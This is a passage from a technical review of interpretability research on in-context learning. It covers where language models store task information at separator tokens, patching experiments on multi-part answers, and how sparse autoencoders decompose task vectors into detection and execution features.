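Template tokens meet both conditions, while content words meet neither. The states at "Answer:" can contain information from the article, even though the word itself is the same in every demonstration. To test this, Bai and colleagues deleted the content words from the prompt instead of only hiding them from the test example. Accuracy was 5.5 to 17.9 points lower than with hidden content in the four models they compared, so the template and stopword states must have contained useful information from the content.

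The labels were always visible and the prompt began with an instruction that named the classes, so these results don't show what the template tokens could do without either. The stopword results are harder to explain. In Llama 2 7B, stopwords alone bring accuracy to 59.4 percent, but adding content brings it back down to 37.9 percent. Either the content interferes with the task, or the runs treated the newline differently, since it counts as both a template token and a stopword.

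Template tokens seem to collect information better when they are the same in every demonstration. When Bai and colleagues replaced the template words with random strings, average accuracy in Llama 13B fell from 70.4 to 49.3 percent. When the random strings also changed from one demonstration to the next, accuracy fell to 24.3 percent. An experimenter who wants to read a task from separators should therefore use the same ones throughout the prompt.

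### When a transferable encoding appears

A separator may encode the task at some points in a prompt and not at others. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tracked this in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, using prompts with "Q:" before each input and "A:" before each answer. They tested Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters and Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion on 14 short-answer tasks.

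A linear classifier was trained to identify the task at each format token ("Q", its colon, the line break, "A" and the final colon). Separately, each token's state was patched into the same token of a zero-shot prompt, with a search for the best layer each time.

The classifiers were almost always right at every format token once the prompt contained a full demonstration, but injection worked almost only with vectors from the colon after "A". A usable encoding thus appears just before an answer, is mostly absent at the next "Q", and reappears before the next answer. Adding demonstrations improved the vectors from the colon after "A" on 12 of the 14 tasks in Gemma 3, roughly in step with in-context accuracy.

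The classifiers stayed accurate on nine list tasks that use the same words, such as picking the first of five words or reversing all five, so vocabulary can't fully explain their success. But the tasks' answers differ in length and order, and a classifier could use those differences.

The failure at other tokens has two possible causes. The state at "Q" may lack a usable encoding, or "Q" in the new prompt may be a poor place to write one. Li and colleagues tried to separate these causes by moving states between different tokens. Writing the state from the colon after "Q" into the final colon partly restored some tasks. In Qwen3, writing the final colon's state into several of the other tokens also partly worked. Part of the sharp contrast between tokens therefore comes from where they wrote the states.

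Part of the decodable signal is also the same at all these tokens. In Gemma 3 27B, classifiers trained only on the other format tokens identified the task at the final colon. They made no errors on most tasks and were correct 75 to 81 percent of the time on list operations.

Two tasks, counting the colours or the fruits among three words, remained hard to transfer. Even after 32 demonstrations, the vector recovered less than half of the in-context accuracy in all three Gemma models. Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires the model to track intermediate results, a process that a single state may not be able to restart. The same tasks failed in Qwen3, but so did translation into French and picking the first of five words. Complexity alone can't explain these failures, and it would be risky to infer from one family of models how a task is encoded.

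The results also depend on the method. Tests with function vectors found the same timing in Qwen3 but failed in Gemma 3, where copied states worked. Li and colleagues suspect that Gemma's normalisation and the growing length of its hidden states make the added vectors too weak. Someone who tried only function vectors could have wrongly concluded that Gemma has no transferable encoding.

### Three thousand tasks

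Tikhonov and colleagues tested the last-token vector on a much wider range of tasks. They selected 3,096 instructions from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and responses, and had Qwen models write at least 30 input-output pairs for each. They extracted vectors from Llama-3-8B after seven demonstrations and injected them into zero-shot prompts. Many of the tasks, such as rewriting a sentence in another style, have no single right answer, so a language model scored each output from 0 to 10, separately for format and correctness.

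On 1,000 randomly chosen tasks, vectors from layer 15 worked best, but the average correctness score stayed below 3 at every layer. Correctness rose markedly at layer 15 for instructions beginning with "convert", "classify" or "analyze", but hardly changed from layer to layer for those beginning with "edit" or "describe".

The vector did well on several tasks that apply one operation to the whole input. It made the model translate a sentence into French, label "World Cup football results" as "Sports", and turn "It's crucial to save water" into "Save water". It failed on two tasks that required a label for each item. When the model had to give the type of each item in "Banana, Pen, Shark", it only repeated the items in different orders. When it had to give the part of speech of each word in a sentence, it only repeated the sentence. With demonstrations, the model produced answers of the right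 kind for both tasks. These answers alternate between copying an item and labelling it, so a vector that only started the answer might not be enough.

Format marks were consistently higher than correctness marks. Tikhonov and colleagues suggest that the vector may encode the task of choosing a class without encoding what the classes mean. But their scoring contributes to this gap, because the judge is instructed to give any class label a high format mark, even if the label is wrong. Using layer 15 for every task may also have made some vectors look worse than they are.

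### Answers with several parts

To find out why complex tasks fail, Tikhonov and colleagues had the model turn a description of a car into a record such as {"color":"red","city":"Sydney","model":"Cullinan"}. At each token of the new answer, they replaced the layer-15 state with the state from one token of the last demonstration's answer, trying every token in turn. In the example they show, only the first of the three colons made the model give the right colour. The state from the arrow before the answer didn't restore any of the answer's tokens.

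They then repeated the comparison on 100 pairs of demonstration prompts and new descriptions. The matched token is the one at the same position in the last demonstration's answer.

| Token to predict | Probability without injection | With a vector at the arrow | With a vector at the matched token |
|---|---|---|---|
| "color" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| The car's colour | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| "city" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
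| The car's city | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| "model" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| The car's model | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The rows for the car's own details are better evidence than the rows for the field names. Every record has the word "color" in the same place, so the injected state may simply contain that word as the next output. The colour itself usually differs between the two cars. If the state had only stored "green" from the demonstration, the model would not output "red", so the state must make the model look for a colour in the new description.

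Tikhonov and colleagues conclude that a single vector often lacks essential information about a complex task, and that the model uses a series of vectors for the task's parts. The car records support this fairly well, but they are one artificial task in one model. Task information also seems to be spread across tokens differently in the records than in the coloured shapes. The model may need several labels together to answer one query about the shapes, while for the records one state at a time is enough, but the useful state changes as the answer proceeds.

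Li and colleagues found the same pattern on answers that combine unrelated tasks, such as "upper, Greece, artists" → "lower, Athens, artistes". The vector from the final colon supported only the first item. They therefore patched the commas inside the answer with states from the matching commas in a prompt with demonstrations. The next item was then correct in 20 to 46 percent of cases, depending on the model, compared with less than 1 percent when they patched the comma with the colon's state. Accuracy on later items stayed below 2 percent, so each comma's state covered only the next item.

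These scores are lower than those for the same tasks done separately. Li and colleagues think the full encoding of a later part may combine information from the colon and the comma, which they could test by patching both. On some longer answers that repeat one task or rearrange a whole list, a single vector still worked beyond the first word, so the number of separate operations seems to matter more than the number of words.

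### Choosing the tokens and recognising an absent encoding

For a single short answer, the token just before it is still the best place to start. If the answer has several parts, using the separator before each part is better than using only the first separator. When the rule is clear only from comparing demonstrations, as in categorisation, the experimenter should also try the labels and the template tokens around them. The experimenter should use development prompts to choose the tokens, as with the layer, because 20 candidate tokens already allow more than a million sets.

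Copying a larger set of states also makes high accuracy easier to achieve and harder to interpret. Copying every state from the demonstrations would give the model almost the whole original prompt, so high accuracy would be expected and would not show which tokens encode the task. Label states should therefore be compared with an equally large set of states from other tokens, and with label states from shuffled demonstrations.

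The pattern of successes and failures can help to distinguish the possibilities, provided that the model does the task well with demonstrations.

| What the experimenter finds | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| One label is enough when patched, and erasing one does little harm | Each label holds a copy of the task |
| Accuracy rises as more labels are patched and falls gradually as more are erased | Each label holds part of the evidence |
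| The last token's vector starts the answer, and vectors from later separators continue it | The model encodes each part when it needs it |
| No patch works at any token or set of tokens tested | The encoding is absent, or the patches don't capture it |

Blocking attention from the query and all later tokens to the real demonstrations, but only above some layer $L$, can narrow down the last case. If accuracy falls, the model was still reading from the demonstrations above layer $L$, so their tokens are the place to look for task information. If accuracy holds, the necessary information had already reached the query or the tokens after it by layer $L$. If a vector copied from the last token at that layer still fails on new queries, either the query's own tokens hold some of the information, or the last token contains something specific to the old query, such as its answer. The same block would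 also help to interpret Hendel and colleagues' conflict experiment.

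## Splitting a task vector into sparse features

A task vector is a list of a few thousand numbers, and passing the injection test doesn't show what it consists of. A vector for French translation might contain one signal for "translate" and another for "French", mixed with traces of the prompt's format. Researchers can use sparse autoencoders to look for these parts.

### A dictionary of directions

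A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. It rests on the hypothesis that a model represents many more features than its hidden states have dimensions, but that only a few are active at once. For a hidden state $h$, the encoder computes an activation for every feature in the dictionary, and the decoder adds up the features' directions in those proportions:

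$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero (some variants also remove small ones), so most features are inactive. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1\big]$$

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction $\hat h$. The second term, the sum of the activations, favours using few features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) trained dictionaries of 73,728 features for Gemma-2-2B, an open model whose hidden states have 2,304 numbers. Researchers usually name a feature after looking at the texts that activate it most.

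### Why direct encoding gives a poor list

Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, averaged the hidden states of arrow tokens in Gemma 1 2B and passed the average through a sparse autoencoder. More than ten features were active on average, most of them irrelevant to the task, and the reconstructed vector had noticeably less effect than the original. They attribute both problems partly to the average being unlike the single states the autoencoder was trained on.

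Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, show that an unfamiliar input can badly mislead the encoder. They computed a mean difference vector for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, then encoded this vector and, for comparison, a vector of zeros.

| Feature | Activation for the corrigibility vector | Activation for a vector of zeros |
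|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |

The activations for a vector of zeros come entirely from the encoder's bias $b_{\text{enc}}$. Ordinary hidden states share an offset that is strongly negative along feature 4888's direction, and a bias of 86.20 cancels it. Subtracting one hidden state from another removes the offset, but the encoder still adds the bias, and lengthening the difference vector doesn't restore the offset.

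The encoder also can't return a negative activation. If a feature has an activation of 5 in the uninformative context and 1 after demonstrations, its value in the difference should be −4. Instead, the encoder returns zero or activates some other feature that points the opposite way. Mayne and colleagues found that 51.2 percent of the features active in their prompts were more active without the wanted behaviour than with it. They suggest encoding the two states separately and subtracting the activations, which allows negative values but introduces the reconstruction error of both.

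Both problems affect difference vectors directly. Kharlapenko and colleagues average states without subtracting anything, so their vectors keep the offset. They also tried encoding each state before averaging, which gives the encoder only ordinary inputs, and found similar performance. Unfamiliar inputs are therefore probably not the main reason for the clutter. After many demonstrations, the state at an arrow contains much besides the task, such as information about the repetitive format, and an accurate decomposition should include that information too.

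### Cleaning the vector

The remedy is an algorithm called task vector cleaning, which judges features by their effect on the answers:

1. Average the arrow's state over 16 prompts with 16 demonstrations each, and encode the average. The activations are the starting weights $\theta$.
2. Decode $\theta$ into a vector, and add it to the arrow's state in zero-shot prompts.
3. Adjust $\theta$ by gradient descent to minimise $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}(\theta) + \lambda \|\theta\|_1$, where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}$ is the negative log probability of the correct answers.
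4. Stop when the number of active features has stayed the same for 50 steps.

The fitting uses 24 input-output pairs, with another 24 for evaluation, and takes less than a minute per task in Gemma 1 2B. Like the trained vectors discussed earlier, it uses correct answers, so it could create an encoding instead of finding one. But it can only reweight or remove features that the encoder found. In the paper's formula, the decoder ignores activations below a threshold, so a feature that starts at zero has no effect on the loss, and gradient descent doesn't raise it.

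Kharlapenko and colleagues tested 23 tasks, mostly from Todd and colleagues' collection. The tasks include recalling facts about people and places, changing word forms, translating, and picking an item from a list. Cleaning removed about 70 percent of the active features while keeping or improving the vector's effect on the loss. The reduction was broadly similar in Phi-3 and in the Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. A competing method, which approximates the vector as closely as possible with a few dictionary directions, almost always did worse, so closeness to the original vector is apparently a poor guide to which parts matter. The improvements in loss over the original vector are less informative, because only the cleaned vector was fitted to correct answers.

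### Features that detect a task and features that execute it

The cleaned vectors contain what the paper calls task-execution features. In ordinary text, these features are most active on the token just before a task is completed. For example, the antonym feature is active on "and" in "hot and cold". Another feature is active in phrases such as "joie de vivre (joy of life)", where an English translation follows a foreign expression. The autoencoders were trained on web text, not on prompts with arrows, so the model seems to use the same features in prose and in demonstrations.

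The researchers found a complementary kind of feature by estimating how much each feature affects the answers at each type of token. These task-detection features are active on the token that completes a task, such as the verb in "by sending". The table shows the share of each kind's total activation that falls on each type of token in prompts with demonstrations.

| Token | Execution features (%) | Detection features (%) |
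|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 89.80 | 0.00 |
| Output | 6.46 | 96.76 |
| Input | 3.20 | 3.22 |
| Line break | 0.54 | 0.01 |

The split partly results from the search, since the cleaning algorithm took execution features from arrow tokens and detection features from output tokens. But features for the general format would have been active at other tokens too. The pattern also agrees with evidence that information about a task collects at label words before the model uses it.

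To test the connection, Kharlapenko and colleagues removed the detection features' directions while holding the attention weights fixed. The matching execution features became much less active on most tasks, but not on naming a person's profession or turning a verb into its "-ing" form. For some tasks, detection was split between several narrow features, including one for journalism, which may explain the weak connection for professions.

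Labeling the features in a task vector shows what its parts represent, which the injection accuracy of the whole vector does not. One execution feature is labeled "next comes gerund form" and another is labeled as predicting a city or country. These labels describe the kind of answer, not a mapping from inputs to outputs. The translation tasks share a feature for switching from English to a foreign language and need another to specify which language. An experimenter can then test each feature separately.

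### Steering with single features

Kharlapenko and colleagues added one feature at a time to the arrow token at layer 12 of Gemma 1 2B, always at a strength of 15, and measured the loss on 32 zero-shot prompts per task. Most features that strongly helped one task had little effect on unrelated tasks, but related tasks, such as translations, often benefited from the same feature. Each cleaned vector generally contained only a few features that could improve the task on their own. Because every feature was added at the same strength, these results are better evidence about the features than the success of a vector with fitted weights.

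The paper reports these effects as changes in loss, which depends on log probability. As in the ranking of attention heads, a feature can therefore look strong when it only raises the right answer's probability from very low to low, for example by making all cities more likely. The main plot also rescales the effects within each task, so each task's best feature looks strong even if its effect is small. An unscaled version in the appendix shows the same broad pattern.

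### Removing features

To find out which features the model uses, Kharlapenko and colleagues set features to zero in prompts with demonstrations. They define the faithfulness of a set of features $C$ as

$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(M)$ is the full model's performance, $m(C)$ is its performance with only the features in $C$ left in place, and $m(\varnothing)$ is its performance with none of them. They counted a feature separately for each type of token and limited the search to layers 10 to 17. Keeping 500 such units gave an average faithfulness of 0.6. When they ablated only layers 11 and 12, 10 to 60 units were enough. Removing the most important units for one task until its faithfulness fell to 0.3 mostly left unrelated tasks intact.

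Disabling a task, however, usually required removing several hundred units, so the few features that survive cleaning are not the whole mechanism. Subtracting single execution features from the arrows in 32-example prompts also had less specific effects than adding them, and subtracting features with no apparent connection to a task often reduced accuracy on it. Several execution features often competed for the same task, and these could substitute for one another when one was missing.

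In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) selected features that are active before the answer in at least 90 percent of a task's prompts in Gemma-2-2B, without fitting them to correct answers. They then removed these features together. The table shows results for a TopK autoencoder, which keeps only the largest activations. Accuracy without removal is 100 percent because the test includes only prompts the model answers correctly.

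| Task | Features removed | Accuracy after removal (%) | After removing similar random features (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy what followed an earlier sequence | 5 | 65.1 | 95.7 |
| Give the label assigned to certain words | 9 | 18.4 | 93.6 |
| Apply a rule about invented words | 22 | 47.1 | 95.7 |
| Translate a word | 14 | 72.9 | 98.2 |

The random features were active about as often and as strongly as the selected ones, so the model does depend on the selected features. But the selected features probably don't specify the individual task. The translation prompts varied the source and target languages, and a feature that is active in nearly all of them can't indicate which language to use. Some features also recurred across the four tasks, and these may support following a pattern in general.

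The size of the effect depends on the autoencoder. For the second task, accuracy was 76.5 percent after removing 25 features from a standard autoencoder with the sum-of-activations penalty, compared with 18.4 percent after removing nine features from a TopK autoencoder.

Hoang and colleagues also found that removing the same feature usually changes the scores of different output words in different prompts. We would expect this of a feature for an operation such as copying, where the right output depends on the query. Listing the words a feature promotes is therefore a poor way to check whether its name is accurate.

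Features can help in choosing demonstrations even if nobody has labeled them. *PULSE* (Hao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) looked for features whose activation tracks how much a set of demonstrations helps, and used about a thousand of them in Gemma 2 2B to choose between candidate sets. With four demonstrations, this method averaged 76.3 percent accuracy on four classification datasets, compared with 73.0 percent for choosing by overall feature similarity and 69.9 percent for choosing at random. A signal spread over a thousand features can predict performance well, but it doesn't split a task into a few parts that a reader could inspect.

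### Whether the dictionary contains the right features

An autoencoder can reconstruct hidden states well and still miss most of the features that produced them. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial states from 3,200 known features, a few of them frequent and many rare. All four types of autoencoder they tested explained 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, and the fourth recovered 43 percent. The recovered features were almost all among the most frequent.

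A task that is rare in web text could therefore have no feature of its own. Kharlapenko and colleagues similarly observe that the readability of their features depends on how often similar tasks appear in the training text. Failing to find a feature for a task is weak evidence that the task vector has no component for it. A useful check would be to inject the remainder $v - \hat v$, the part of the task vector that the reconstruction leaves out. If the remainder makes the model do the task, the dictionary has missed something important.

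Plausible feature names are not strong evidence either. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders whose feature directions had to stay close to their random starting values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of editing facts, while ordinary ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. The constraint still allowed considerable learning, since up to 36 percent of a direction's squared length could differ from the random start. The editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62 when the random directions were completely fixed. Running task vector cleaning on both kinds of dictionary would show how much of its success depends on learned features.

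Training a dictionary from a different random start can also produce a different list of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that two dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared only about 30 percent of them. Overlap was higher for smaller dictionaries and for gated ones, the type Kharlapenko and colleagues trained for Gemma 1 2B.

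*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports more reassuring results. Across 96 autoencoders trained on GPT-2, a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs on average. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct states and predict text. The unstable features together spanned much the same space in each run, so the autoencoders seem to divide that space in different ways. An execution feature that improves task performance by itself is probably more likely to be stable than an average feature, but repeating the analysis with a second dictionary would test this directly.

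The training loss can also influence how a dictionary divides a task vector into features. Suppose the model encodes French translation as $t + f$, where $t$ and $f$ are orthogonal unit vectors for "translate" and "French". A dictionary with separate features needs two activations of 1, a sum of 2. A dictionary with a single feature in the direction $(t + f)/\sqrt{2}$ needs one activation of about 1.41. Both reconstruct the vector perfectly, but the penalty on the sum of activations favours the merged feature if the dictionary has room for it. Finding one feature for "translate into French" would therefore not show that the model treats it as a single unit. Finding separate features is somewhat better evidence of separate parts, because the penalty discourages that split.
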